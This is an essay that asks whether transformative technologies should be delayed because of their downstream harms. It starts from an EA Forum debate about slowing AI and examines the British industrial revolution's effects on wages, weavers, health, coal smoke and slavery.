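# Should transformative technologies be slowed because of their downstream harms? The industrial revolution as a test case

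## The question and the test case

A transformative technology is a technology, or a cluster of them, that changes how most people in a society live and work. The standard example is the British industrial revolution, when machines, coal and factories remade the British economy between about 1760 and 1860. Technologies on this scale also cause downstream harms, which follow from a technology's spread through later events and often fall on people who had no say in its adoption. Nobody can foresee all of these harms, so some people favor precautionary delay, which means slowing or postponing a technology because of harms that are possible but not established. Others would go ahead and correct the harms as they appear.

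In a short exchange on the EA Forum on 3 February 2024, Matthew Barnett used the industrial revolution to challenge an argument for delaying AI. The forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and reasoning how to do the most good. Barnett, who mentions in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that he cofounded an AI startup, disagrees with most of the movement about slowing AI down. In *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread begun in 2020, he asked why so few effective altruists had explored the case for speeding AI up, and went through the reasons they might give. One was option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. On this argument, AI will change the world a great deal, so delaying it keeps options open. Barnett replied that the same reasoning would have favoured delaying the industrial revolution, and asked whether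 effective altruists would accept that.

A commenter, emre kaplan, defended the rule. Kaplan argued that the changes AI brings will probably be irreversible and that people are still learning about it, so time spent thinking beforehand lowers the risk of getting stuck with a poor result. In kaplan's view, raising the chance of a utopia over a mediocre future by 2 percent would matter far more than reaching utopia ten years sooner. The gain would outweigh the ten-year delay if utopia lasted more than about 500 years, assuming that the mediocre future is about as good as the present and that the 2 percent means percentage points.

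Barnett replied that all actions are irreversible in a sense, large ones more so, so kaplan's argument seemed to amount to a general rule of delaying large changes. Barnett added that such a rule would have paused many kinds of material and moral progress in the past. A third participant, Michael_PJ, said that people in the eighteenth century probably could not have used whatever they learned by waiting, but that delay might have been right if they could have. Michael_PJ also argued that caution may have been the correct attitude beforehand, even though it is easy to see in hindsight that industrialisation went well overall.

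### Britain from 1760 to 1860

The economic historian Robert Allen, in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2010), defines the period by three groups of inventions: cotton machinery for spinning and weaving, ironmaking with coal, and steam power. A woman with a spinning wheel made about a pound of coarse cotton yarn in a day. The spinning jenny, which James Hargreaves built in the mid-1760s, cut that to a couple of hours. Richard Arkwright's water frame, patented in 1769, spun with rollers that a water wheel could drive, which moved the work from cottages into mills. Abraham Darby had found in 1709 how to smelt iron with coke (coal baked to drive off its impurities) instead of charcoal. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines, and James Watt and others later made engines that burned much less fuel.

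People followed the work. Manchester had fewer than 10,000 inhabitants in 1700, according to Campop (2024), a group of population historians at Cambridge, and about 89,000 by 1801. The fast-growing towns were mostly on or near coalfields. In England and Wales, 50.2 per cent of people lived in urban districts in 1851 and 54.6 per cent in 1861, according to Vision of Britain's copy of the *1911 Census of England and Wales, General Report*.

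Economic growth in the industrial revolution was slower than the word "revolution" suggests. In 1960 the economist Walt Rostow described a "take-off", a short period in which investment and growth rose sharply. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts calls that account profoundly misleading in *Industrialization* (2014), a survey of the evidence. By his figures, output per person grew by 0.4 per cent a year from 1760 to 1800, 0.3 per cent from 1800 to 1830 and 0.9 per cent from 1830 to 1860. Compounded, that is about 28 per cent over the first seventy years and 31 per cent over the next thirty. Population was also growing fast, and an observer in 1700 would have been astonished if income per head had merely not fallen. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4 per cent of workers. Crafts's later review, *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial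 revolution* (2021), again finds a gradual acceleration and reports that its explanation remains controversial.

Historians also disagree about the dates. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) compares English wages with the size of the population. Wages rose when plague killed workers and fell as the population recovered. By 1630 both had returned almost exactly to their levels of 1300, which implies that workers had become no more productive in between. After that, wages were higher than the size of the population would predict. Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity began to grow around 1600, at about 2 per cent a decade, and sped up to 5 per cent a decade after 1810. Employment records also suggest an early start. The University of Cambridge's *‘Nation of makers’* summarises a project that draws on more than 160 million records. It reports that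 the share of working men who made goods rose from 28 to 42 per cent between 1600 and 1700, before there were any steam-powered mills. These findings make it harder to say what slowing technology would have changed. A slowdown imposed in 1780 would have affected the machines, but not the long shift into manufacturing that came before them.

The dispute over causes also bears on the question. Allen argues that the famous machines came from Britain because inventing them was profitable there. British wages were high and coal was cheap, so a device that saved labour and used capital or fuel was worth its cost. Allen estimates that buying a jenny in the 1770s returned 38 per cent in England and 2.5 per cent in France, but made a loss in India. Crafts finds Allen's explanation appealing but incomplete. The jenny would already have been profitable at English wages of 1650, more than a century before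 anyone built one. Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for his work on this subject, puts more weight on ideas. According to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Joel Mokyr* (2025), he showed that innovations keep following one another only when people understand scientifically why they work, and he stressed a society's openness to change. Other scholars stress law and political institutions.

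If Allen is right, a government that wanted to slow invention could have done so by changing the prices that inventors faced. This would have had less effect if invention depended largely on luck or genius. Crafts argues that each year brought only a small chance of a key advance, so nobody could have predicted when it would come, or perhaps even where. If so, a cautious minister in 1750 would not have known which inventions to slow.

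### Banning, slowing, redirecting and mitigating

"Stopping" a technology can mean several policies with very different drawbacks. One is a ban, which forbids the technology in at least some places. Early modern Europe had bans on whole lines of business. According to the University of Cambridge account, textile making was prohibited in the countryside around Leiden, and a Swedish rule kept shops out of rural areas until the nineteenth century. The project's leader, Leigh Shaw-Taylor, connects such restrictions with the power of trade guilds, so they are evidence that authorities could forbid an activity, but not that anyone did so out of caution.

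Slowing a technology means delaying its arrival or limiting how fast it spreads, for instance through a tax on machines or a cap on new licences, while keeping it legal or promising to legalise it later. Critics often treat this as a ban. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, from AI Impacts, includes one such objection: is the plan never to build powerful AI, and to die when the sun swallows the Earth? That is a fair complaint against a permanent ban, but defenders of a twenty-year delay have to justify only postponing the benefits by twenty years.

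Redirecting changes which version of a technology people build. A government might have rewarded engines that burned less coal, or favoured water wheels over steam. Mitigation reduces the harms while people keep using the technology, through laws, public works or compensation. Britain eventually did some of this. Crafts notes that later nineteenth-century spending on local public goods significantly reduced the health risks of working in textile towns. These categories can overlap. A ban with an expiry date is a delay, and a safety rule that makes mills more expensive to run slows their spread, whatever its purpose.

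It also matters whether a policy slows invention or adoption, because the two can be generations apart. Steam is the clearest case, with a very long delay that nobody had planned. Newcomen's engine dates from 1712 and Watt's patent from 1769, but water supplied more power to British industry than steam until about 1830. Crafts reports estimates that steam added 0.01 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth before 1800 and 0.02 points between 1800 and 1830. The figure reached 0.41 points only between 1850 and 1870.

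Most downstream harms come with adoption. Thousands of engines change the air of a whole city, while a single one affects only its workshop. Adoption is therefore the natural thing to slow, but slowing it can also delay improvements, because people improve machines largely by using them. Allen describes a long second stage after each great invention, in which engineers, owners and operators studied the machines at work and cut their running costs. Pumping engines burned 44 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour in 1727 and 3 pounds in 1847. A country that had limited itself to a few engines might have waited much longer for the cleaner ones. Adoption could also stall for reasons unrelated to policy. Britain had more than 20,000 jennies in 1787, while France had 900 in 1790, because at French wages the machine was barely profitable.

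### The argument for delay

Michael_PJ's reply to Barnett relies on a distinction that matters throughout this subject. An ex ante judgement assesses a choice by what people could have known when they made it, while an ex post judgement assesses it by how things turned out. A driver who runs a red light has chosen badly even if he gets home safely. Similarly, the good outcome of industrialisation does not settle whether people were right to rush into it, and the people who now call it good are the ones who benefited from it. But the distinction does not by itself justify delay. Caution is right only if the dangers are serious on the evidence available at the time and people can do something useful about them.

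Even a judgment made in hindsight needs a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened had people chosen differently. For a question about delay, the right comparison is an industrial revolution that came later or more slowly. Modern medicine and full shops are strong evidence that Britain did better by industrialising than it would have done by never industrialising, but much weaker evidence that it did better than if it had industrialised twenty years later.

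Spelled out for the industrial revolution, the argument for delay needs seven premises:

1. The technology did great harm.
2. People could not predict the harms well enough to prevent them one by one.
3. Unpredictability of this kind is a reason for restraint.
4. Waiting would have reduced the harms.
5. That reduction was worth more than the benefits that waiting would have postponed.
6. A government, or someone else, could have carried out the delay without doing worse damage.
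7. Nothing milder would have served as well.

The premises are of different kinds. Whether the machines did great harm is partly a matter of measurement, and historians still disagree about basic facts such as what happened to wages. Whether unpredictability is a reason for restraint is a question for philosophers and decision theorists, and historical records can't settle it. As listed, the premises also rely on hindsight. To turn them into advice for a minister in 1780, "did great harm" has to become "had a serious chance of doing great harm", and the premises about what waiting would achieve, and what would be lost by it, have to become claims about what that minister could reasonably have expected.

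The argument needs all seven premises, so a critic of delay has to refute only one. However terrible the mills were, the argument fails if waiting would have changed nothing, or if factory laws and sewers would have reduced the harms just as well. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each premise, and who treats them as independent, should be only about 48 per cent sure of all seven. The premises are not really independent (the worse the harms, the more likely it is that reducing them was worth a wait), so the true figure could be a good deal higher. Refuting a premise would not prove that haste was right, because someone might still hold that nobody may impose such harms on people who never agreed to them, whatever the benefits.

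Judged against this list, the two sides of the EA Forum exchange disagree less than they seem to. Barnett challenges the step from uncertainty to restraint, arguing that if a rule would have held back the industrial revolution, that counts against the rule. Michael_PJ defends that step but gives up the claim that waiting would have helped in this case, because people at the time could not have used what they learned. Both can therefore oppose having delayed the spinning jenny and still disagree about whether to delay a future technology.

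The premises can hold for one technology and fail for another. Matthew Yglesias argues in *Technological progress isn't always good* (2026) that the Luddites, the artisans who smashed machines, were wrong, but that this doesn't make every opponent of a technology wrong. When Barnett wrote in April 2024 that it was difficult to name even one technology that society clearly regulates too little, another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, named synthetic biology and gain-of-function research, the deliberate alteration of pathogens to give them new abilities. An escaped pathogen can spread across the world before anyone has drafted a law about it, which leaves far less room to correct the harm than when a spinning mill ruins a town's weavers. The benefits also differ. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), Barnett bases the case for speed largely on what AI could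 do for billions of people alive now, through faster medical progress and greater prosperity. The spinning jenny offered the first generation of mill workers no comparable prospect, so they would have lost less by waiting a few decades.

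## What industrialisation did to the first generations of British workers

The argument for delay begins with the claim that the technology did great harm, and British workers were among the first people it could have harmed. Economists now agree that industrialisation eventually made ordinary people much richer, but they dispute when it began to. According to Econlib, an economics website, pessimists see no marked improvement in living standards until the 1840s or 1850s, while most optimists think living standards were rising by the 1810s or 1820s, or even earlier. The date matters to the question of delay because a weaver born in 1770 probably got nothing from a rise in wages that began in 1845.

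### Measuring a real wage

A real wage is the amount of goods that a worker's pay will buy. To follow it over time, historians collect money wages from surviving records and divide them by a price index. The index tracks the cost of a basket of goods, with each good weighted by its share of a typical family's spending. These weights matter most when prices move in different directions, as they did during the industrial revolution, when cotton cloth became much cheaper while bad harvests and war pushed up the price of food.

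The estimated change in real wages can depend heavily on how much of a family's budget goes on clothing, as an invented example shows. In it, money wages and food prices both rise by 50 per cent and clothing prices fall by 40 per cent. If a family spends a tenth of its budget on clothing and the rest on food, its cost of living rises by 41 per cent and its real wage by 6 per cent. If clothing takes a quarter of the budget instead, the cost of living rises by only 27.5 per cent and the real wage by 18 per cent, nearly three times as much.

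The most widely accepted estimates come from *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998), by the economic historian Charles Feinstein. He estimated the earnings of male and female manual workers from 1770 to 1870 and adjusted them for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of living in towns. By his estimates, an average working-class family's living standards rose by less than 15 per cent from the 1780s to the 1850s, or at most about 0.2 per cent a year.

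Gregory Clark, the leading optimist, estimates that real wages rose by 46.5 per cent between 1780 and 1840, compared with 12 per cent in Feinstein's series. Crafts and Mills (2020), in *The Race between Population and Technology*, trace the difference to the price indices. Allen (2007), in *Pessimism Preserved*, examined the sources behind both indices, accepting some of Clark's changes and rejecting many others. His combined index was much closer to Feinstein's.

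A newer series revises the wages instead of the prices. Most earlier estimates of annual income start from day wages, although nobody knows how many days a labourer worked in a year. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019), in *Unreal wages?*, used payments to workers hired by the year and found that the older estimates understate incomes during the industrial revolution. They attribute the long growth in incomes to an "industrious revolution", in which people worked more, so some of the extra income came from giving up free time.

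### Engels' pause

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compared Feinstein's wage figures with estimates of national output. Between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose by 46 per cent and the average real wage by 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900 output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book on the English working class accused industrialists of growing rich on their workers' misery. The worst stretch was from 1800 to 1830, when output per worker grew by 0.63 per cent a year and the real wage did not grow. The annual return on capital rose from about 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 per cent in the middle of the nineteenth.

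Crafts (2020), in the working paper *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, published in a journal in 2022, finds a smaller gap between growth in output per worker and growth in wages. Crafts calculates that output per worker rose by 39 per cent using Allen's method, and that wages rose by 18 per cent using Allen's price index.

| Measure | Change, 1780 to 1840 |
|---|---|
| Real wages, Feinstein | +12% |
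| Real wages, Feinstein's money wages with Allen's prices | +18% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | +35% |
| Real wages, Clark | +46.5% |
| Output per worker, Allen | +46% |
| Output per worker, Crafts's correction | +39% |

All of these series show the average worker earning at least as much in 1840 as in 1780. Pessimists object that workers gained so little from sixty years of famous inventions.

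Crafts also denies that workers' share of national income fell. Calculating that share means dividing wages by the price of everything Britain produced, rather than by the price of what workers bought, such as bread and rent. On that measure, wages rose by about 44 per cent between 1780 and 1840, slightly faster than output per worker. On this basis, labour's share rose from 55.8 per cent of national income in 1800 to 60.2 per cent in 1860, whereas Allen's figures show it falling to 44.4 per cent. Profits also took a larger share, 31.3 per cent in 1860 compared with 17.2 per cent in 1770, but the gain came at the expense of landlords, whose rents fell from 21.8 to 8.5 per cent of income.

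Allen had partly anticipated this objection. At current prices, which need no price index, labour's share still fell from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841. But that calculation relies on older estimates of national income. Allen later studied social tables, which are contemporary estimates of how many families belonged to each class and what they earned, and found that labour's share was 56.6 per cent in both 1798 and 1846. Crafts probably has the stronger argument.

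Some of the gains that workers missed went abroad rather than to the mill owners. The price of British exports relative to imports fell by 44 per cent between 1801 and 1840, so foreign customers got a good part of the benefit of cheap cotton. Where the gains went matters for judging the mill owners, but it made no difference to how much food a Lancashire family could buy.

### Why wages might lag behind machines

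Allen's explanation of the pause in wage growth matters even if the pause was milder than he first thought, because it implies that the workers' bad decades were a stage that growth had to pass through. His 2009 model starts from a production function, Y = f(AL, K, T), in which national output Y depends on labour L, capital K (machines, buildings, houses), land T and technology A. Technology multiplies labour, so doubling A has the same effect on output as doubling the workforce. The wage equals labour's share of income times output per worker, so if output per worker grows while wages stand still, labour's share must be falling.

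The process began with inventions. Allen estimates that his index of technology grew by 0.4 per cent a year from 1770 to 1801 and by 1.3 per cent a year from 1801 to 1830. Workers could now produce more, but only with machines to tend, mills to work in and houses near the mills, so the demand for capital jumped. Employers could not easily use more labour instead. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at about 0.2, which means that a 10 per cent change in their relative price changes the ratio in which employers use them by only 2 per cent. Because capital was scarce and hard to replace, its owners earned high returns and profits took a larger share of income.

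The profits then paid for the missing capital. Household budgets suggest that workers on average saved nothing, whereas capitalists saved about 20 per cent of their profits and landowners about 14 per cent of their rents. As income moved towards capitalists, investment rose from about 6 per cent of national output in 1760 to 11 per cent in the 1830s. By mid-century the capital stock was growing as fast as the workforce measured by what it could produce (AL). Labour's share of income stopped falling, and wages began to rise in step with productivity.

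Allen ran the model from 1770 to 1913, and it reproduced both the flat wages and the date at which they began to rise. He had fitted it only to the income shares of 1770 and 1860, so the match in timing is evidence in its favour. The overall fall in labour's share does not count as further evidence, because he fitted the model to a labour share of 68 per cent in 1770 and 58 per cent in 1860. He also derived the low elasticity, the most important number in the model, from those shares, so it loses its support if Crafts is right that labour's share hardly changed. Allen does report that the model works almost as well with Clark's wages, which show a weaker pause.

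Allen has since moved away from models of this type. In *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (2021), he argues that they fit the late nineteenth century much better than the industrial revolution. He attributes flat average pay to competition between factories and hand workers. Pay rose in the cotton mills and the building trades and fell in the hand trades, and the two changes roughly cancelled out.

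### The handloom weavers

Spinning machines made handloom weavers prosperous before power looms ruined them. In the 1780s thousands of spinning jennies and hundreds of Arkwright's mills were producing cheap yarn, which still had to be woven by hand. By Crafts's figures, the number of handloom weavers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, and their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. According to Allen, they made up a tenth of the male workforce by 1820.

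Handloom weavers' high pay made it worthwhile to perfect the power loom. By 1830 their pay had fallen back to 75 pence a week. The trade still employed 240,000 people fifteen years after pay began to fall, but only 43,000 by 1850. Allen suggests that weavers stayed because weaving was the work they knew, and they sank into poverty before they gave it up.

Displaced weavers took up framework knitting, which was easy to learn, and their arrival pushed down earnings there as well. Britain had almost 50,000 knitting frames in 1844, and by then poverty was endemic among the men who worked them. It eased only when steam-powered factories replaced the old frames. In lace-making, many thousands of women worked at home on pillows at the start of the century, making five meshes a minute, and their lace sold for 100 shillings a square yard. By the 1850s steam machines made 40,000 meshes a minute and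 the price had dropped to sixpence, a two-hundredth of what it had been. The machine operators were well-paid men with a trade union. They and the buyers gained enormously, but the women lost their living, and nobody compensated them from the gains.

Crafts weighs these losses against the new work that appeared elsewhere. The lower middle class grew from 8.6 per cent of families in 1798 to 15.4 per cent in 1846. Although this was a large change in under fifty years, a fifty-year-old weaver was unlikely to become a clerk.

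The handloom weavers are the strongest evidence that industrialisation did great harm, because their losses were severe and the power loom plainly caused them. Whether delay would have helped depends on which machine was delayed. If the power loom had spread more slowly, the weavers of 1805 would have had more years of good pay, and older men might have retired before the crash. But high pay would also have kept attracting newcomers, so the eventual collapse could have hurt even more people. If spinning machines had spread more slowly, both the boom and the bust would have been milder, and most of the 240,000 weavers would never have taken up the trade.

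### Hours, health and childhood

Gallardo Albarrán (2022), in *Industrialization, health and human welfare*, describes a welfare index, built with Herman de Jong, that combines annual income, life expectancy, working time and income inequality. In their data, real wages fell by almost 0.3 per cent a year between 1760 and 1800. Life expectancy at birth rose by five years, enough to offset that loss, but working hours and inequality also rose, and overall welfare fell by about 0.3 per cent a year. From 1800 to 1850, hours and inequality stopped rising, health stagnated, wages grew, and welfare rose by 0.7 per cent a year. Compounded, these rates give a fall in welfare of about 11 per cent over the first forty years and a rise of about 42 per cent over the next fifty.

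The decline before 1800 is less certain than the improvement after it. Allen estimates that real wages grew by 0.39 per cent a year between 1760 and 1800, and Crafts estimates that they grew by 0.30 per cent a year from 1770. Replacing the falling wages with either estimate would probably turn the loss into a gain. The improvement after 1800 came late. On Crafts's figures, real earnings rose by less than 5 per cent between 1800 and 1830, and then by 30 per cent in the next twenty years. Someone who started work at twelve in 1800 was over forty before pay improved much.

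It is also hard to know how much machines contributed to the rise in working hours or the gain in life expectancy. Gallardo Albarrán estimates that annual working time rose from roughly 2,500 to 3,200 hours, equivalent to going from 48 to 62 hours a week with no holidays. But the rise came before 1800, when few people worked in factories, and the number of days people worked had been rising since the late sixteenth century. Similarly, the gain in life expectancy before 1800 owed little to industry. Crafts and Mills attribute the fall in deaths from the late eighteenth century to better ways of fighting epidemic disease, especially smallpox.

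Industrialisation most clearly shortened lives in the growing towns. Estimates by the demographer Robert Woods, reproduced by the Bank of England, put life expectancy at birth in the 1810s at 43.3 years in the countryside, 36.0 in London and 32.5 in other large towns. By the 1860s it had risen everywhere, by about three years in the countryside and half a year in the large towns. Yet the figure for England and Wales as a whole barely moved, from 41.1 years to 41.2, because the population was shifting from the healthier places to the deadlier ones. A couple who left a village for a mill town might earn more, but a child born to them there could expect to live about eleven years less. Cheap building was part of the problem. Allen links the poor state of the towns to a shortage of capital, which led builders to put up as little housing and infrastructure as they could.

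Evidence on height also counts against the optimists. Adult height reflects how well people ate and how often they were ill in childhood. Crafts and Mills cite recent surveys reporting that heights declined and food supplies per person probably fell somewhat in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. This is difficult to reconcile with Clark's wage estimates, although childhood disease in crowded towns could have stunted people who ate no worse than their parents.

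Children also worked more. Crafts and Mills, citing the historian Jane Humphries, refer to a much-expanded use of child labour, and to estimates that unskilled work grew from about 30 per cent of jobs in the first half of the eighteenth century to about 40 per cent in the first half of the nineteenth. Child labour complicates any measure of family income because a child's wages raise what the household can buy, so a family that sent a child to work can look better off on paper.

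### War, food prices, machines or population

The average worker's pay bought slightly more than before, but only in exchange for longer hours, and large groups did much worse than the average. Delaying a technology can only prevent harms that the technology causes, so the argument about delay depends partly on what held wages back.

One explanation for the pause is that food was expensive for reasons that had little to do with machines. Bad harvests and the wars with Napoleon raised food prices, and then the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept them high until 1846. In the series that Crafts and Mills use, a spike in grain prices left real earnings in 1800 18 per cent below their 1780 level, though by 1820 they were 7 per cent above it. Allen sets these causes aside because his model reproduces the pause without them. That is a weak reason, since a model can fit the record and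 still leave out something that mattered. If food prices caused the pause, repealing the Corn Laws earlier would have helped workers more than postponing the spinning mill, which would not have made bread cheaper.

If Allen's 2009 model is right, the effect of slowing industrialisation depends on what a government slows. Holding productivity growth at its pre-industrial rate prevents the rise in inequality, but it also prevents any growth. A gentler pace of invention might have let capital keep up, making the pause in wage growth shorter or shallower but the eventual gain smaller. Slowing investment once the inventions had arrived would have been the worst choice. A heavy tax on profits or a cap on new mills would have cut the saving that eventually ended the shortage of capital, so wages would have stayed flat for longer. In Allen's 2021 account, the average wage rose only when factories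 had replaced the hand trades, so a slower replacement would have been easier on each weaver but would also have delayed the rise in the average.

The third explanation, population growth, is the most awkward for anyone who favours delay. Population grew by about 0.36 per cent a year between 1700 and 1770 and by 1.13 per cent a year over the next fifty years. More workers competing for the same land and capital push wages down. When Allen reran his model with a constant population, the pause almost disappeared. But population growth cannot be the whole cause, because it was just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising.

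Crafts and Mills estimate that real wages grow by c − βn per cent a year, where n is the growth rate of the population, β is how strongly population growth depresses wages, and c is how fast technical progress raises the demand for labour. Wages hold steady when n equals c/β, so this is the fastest the population can grow without wages falling. Before 1760, c was 1.28 and β was 3.18, so the limit was 0.4 per cent a year. From 1761 to 1850 the limit was about 1.5 per cent, the same rate that population growth reached at its peak, around the end of the Napoleonic Wars.

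Crafts and Mills then asked how wages would have moved in other circumstances. Without the sudden fall in deaths and rise in births, real earnings would have grown by 1.15 per cent a year between 1780 and 1840 instead of 0.15 per cent. With the actual population growth but only the old rate of technical progress, they would have fallen to 12 per cent of their 1780 level by 1840. Crafts and Mills say this last result is unrealistic, since such a collapse would have drastically changed births and deaths long before then, but they use it to show how large a threat population growth posed. On this view, Feinstein and other pessimists should compare the workers of 1840 with the workers of an 1840 without industry, rather than with those of 1780.

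The estimates behind this are imprecise. For the years after 1760, the standard error of β is twice as large as β itself. Crafts, drawing on an earlier estimate by the same two economists, uses a β of only 0.7 for the pre-industrial economy and gets a much milder counterfactual, in which the population growth of 1770 to 1820 would have cut real wages by about 25 per cent. They actually rose by 11.6 per cent. Workers would have lost from a twenty-year delay under either estimate. If the population had grown by 1.13 per cent a year over that time at the old pace of progress, real wages would have fallen by about 9 per cent using the smaller β and by more than a third using the larger one.

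A comparison of two counties supports the same conclusion. Between 1770 and 1840, according to Crafts and Mills, the population of industrial Lancashire rose by about 370 per cent and real wages there rose by 23 per cent. In Dorset, which stayed agricultural, the population rose by only 80 per cent and real wages fell by 25 per cent. The wage figures are rough because they rely on a national price index, as none exists for single counties. Industrialisation also affected Dorset, since factory goods competed with cottage work across the country. Still, the comparison makes it hard to conclude that farm labourers in the south suffered from too much industry nearby.

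All this assumes that the population would have grown without industrialisation. The fall in deaths probably did not depend on industry, as vaccination would have worked just as well in a country of farmers. Whether the rise in births depended on industry is less clear. Births rose mainly because more people married, and they married younger. Some historians attribute this to the spread of wage work, which let couples set up house without waiting for a farm or a workshop. Others point to poor relief that paid allowances for children, or to changing customs, and the age at marriage fell similarly in places with very different economies. Crafts and Mills doubt that industry was the main cause but leave the question open. They concede that if industry had caused the whole rise in population, workers in the early nineteenth century would have earned about as much without industrialisation.

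## Harms to people elsewhere and later

Wage series cover only the people who earned the wages. Industrialisation also harmed people who never worked in a British mill, among them infants who breathed coal smoke, enslaved people who picked cotton in Mississippi, and people who now live in a warmer climate. Economists call such a harm an externality because it falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. If these effects were large enough, the technology did great harm even though the average British worker ended up slightly better off.

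A list of these harms is not enough to justify delay. If the machines worsened a harm that already existed, only the increase counts against them. And a slower start would have helped only if it had prevented or reduced the harm, instead of moving it to a later generation.

### Coal smoke

Hardly anyone measured air pollution in Victorian towns, so economists have had to infer the cost of smoke from other evidence. Williamson (1981), in *Urban Disamenities, Dark Satanic Mills, and the British Standard of Living Debate*, inferred it from wages. Employers in an unpleasant town must pay extra to attract workers, and the extra pay shows how much the workers mind living there. He used infant mortality as an index of how bad each town was. Unskilled workers needed only a small premium to live in the worst towns, and he concluded that the effects were trivial.

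Workers can ask for extra pay only for dangers they know about, and infants can't ask for it at all. Hanlon (2016), in *Coal Smoke and the Costs of the Industrial Revolution*, raises a different objection. Smoke may also make people worse at their jobs, in which case employers in a smoky city want fewer workers, the city grows less, rents stay lower, and people will live there for less pay. This lowers wages while the unpleasantness of the smoke raises them, so the wage premium can be close to zero even when smoke does a lot of harm. Both effects reduce the number of jobs, so Hanlon studied employment instead.

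Hanlon used the census to count workers in 26 industries in 31 of the largest English cities, every ten years from 1851 to 1911. He took the coal each industry burned per worker from the 1907 Census of Production. Metalworking and brickmaking used more than forty tons per worker a year, textiles about ten, and clothing less than two. He used each city's starting mix of industries, and the growth of those industries in other cities, to predict how fast its employment and coal use should have grown. He then compared cities with similar predicted job growth but different predicted coal growth.

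Cities with faster predicted coal growth added fewer jobs. In Hanlon's preferred estimates, an extra 1 per cent of coal use cut employment in a city's industries by 1.2 to 1.5 per cent over two decades. Coal growth one standard deviation above the average (about 0.18 on the logarithmic scale he used) therefore reduced a city's employment growth by 21 to 26 percentage points, when average growth was about 44 per cent. The main weakness of this method is that coal-intensive industries might have slowed cities' growth for some other reason. Hanlon controlled for firm size, exports, skill and several other traits, and the effect remained. He also reassigned the coal figures among the industries at random 1,000 times, and fewer than 1 per cent of these reassignments produced a negative effect as large.

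Hanlon and Williamson disagree less than their conclusions suggest. When Hanlon used wages, rents and prices from 1905 to estimate how much smoke worsened life for city residents, he too found a modest effect. He attributes most of the damage to lost productivity, which Williamson's method could not detect.

Some of this harm appears to have been avoidable. A parliamentary Coal Commission reported in 1871 that British industry wasted coal on a huge scale. Stokers piled it on carelessly, and in some districts they boasted of how much they burned. Most boilers stood uncovered in the wind and rain, although insulating boilers and engines could have saved an estimated 30 per cent. Owners had little reason to save coal, because it was cheap, the rules were weak and most of the smoke settled on other people. Hanlon calculated that if coal use had grown by 10 per cent less between 1851 and 1911,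 at no cost to industry, the 31 cities would have had 1.5 million more residents in 1911, and 38 per cent of the English population instead of 34.

Clay, Lewis and Severnini (2023), in *The Historical Impact of Coal on Cities*, give the same figures of 1.5 million and four percentage points when they describe the published version of the study. That version, Hanlon's *Coal Smoke, City Growth, and the Costs of the Industrial Revolution* (2020), is a little more cautious in its summary, saying that urbanisation would have been "higher", whereas in 2016 Hanlon wrote "substantially higher". Some caution is right, because the population figure in the working paper rests on an estimate only about one and a half times its standard error, which is weaker evidence than he has for employment. The extra residents would also have come from somewhere else, mostly the countryside, Ireland or among people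 who would otherwise have emigrated to America, so the 1.5 million measures how strongly smoke affected where people lived, not how many people it harmed.

Deaths are a more direct measure. Beach and Hanlon (2018), in *Coal Smoke and Mortality in an Early Industrial Economy*, estimated coal use across England and Wales in the 1850s. Industrial districts might have had high death rates for other reasons, such as poverty or bad water, so Beach and Hanlon compared places just downwind of the big coal users with similar places just upwind. Death rates were higher downwind (Economic History Society, *Effects of Coal-Based Air Pollution on Mortality Rates*, 2018). A one standard deviation increase in coal use raised infant mortality by 6 to 8 per cent, though Clay and colleagues, describing the same work, give a wider range of 1.7 to 10 per cent. Industrial coal accounted for roughly a third of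 the extra mortality in towns, and in Manchester, Sheffield and Birmingham it shortened life expectancy by more than 5 per cent.

*Pollution and Mortality in the 19th Century* estimates that the growth of industrial coal use between 1851 and 1900 reduced life expectancy by at least 0.57 years, and values that loss at between a third and all of one year's national output. British output more than doubled over the same period, so growth was still a net gain even at the higher figure, if one is willing to add deaths and incomes together.

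Smoke also affected people born long afterwards. The wind in England blows mostly from the west and carried smoke over the eastern side of industrial towns, so richer families moved to the west and poorer ones stayed in the east. By the late nineteenth century, the share of low-skilled workers was about 20 percentage points higher in Manchester's most polluted neighbourhoods than in its cleanest, according to the Economics Observatory, a website where economists explain research. The division was still visible in 2011 between the districts that had been most and least polluted, decades after the smoke had gone.

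Coal smoke was a problem before the factories. John Evelyn published a pamphlet against it in 1661, according to the Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal*. The machines made it much worse and spread it to towns that had had little smoke before. Starting industrialization twenty years later would mostly have exposed a later set of infants to the same smoke. Better stoking and insulated boilers would have spared many of them, and engineers knew how to provide both by 1871.

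### Cotton and slavery

British merchants began trading in enslaved Africans in the 1560s, two centuries before the spinning jenny. British ships carried more than 2.5 million enslaved people across the Atlantic between 1701 and 1807, according to *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution* (Heblich, Redding and Voth, 2023). Cotton machinery cannot have caused the slave trade, because the trade was already large before the machinery was invented.

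Slavery may also have contributed to industrialisation. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that its profits paid for British factories. Critics answer that slave trading earned only about 0.5 per cent of national income, while Williams's defenders point to slaveholding, which by one estimate earned ten times as much. Heblich and colleagues tested the idea by comparing places within Britain, using records of the compensation Parliament paid to slaveholders after 1833.

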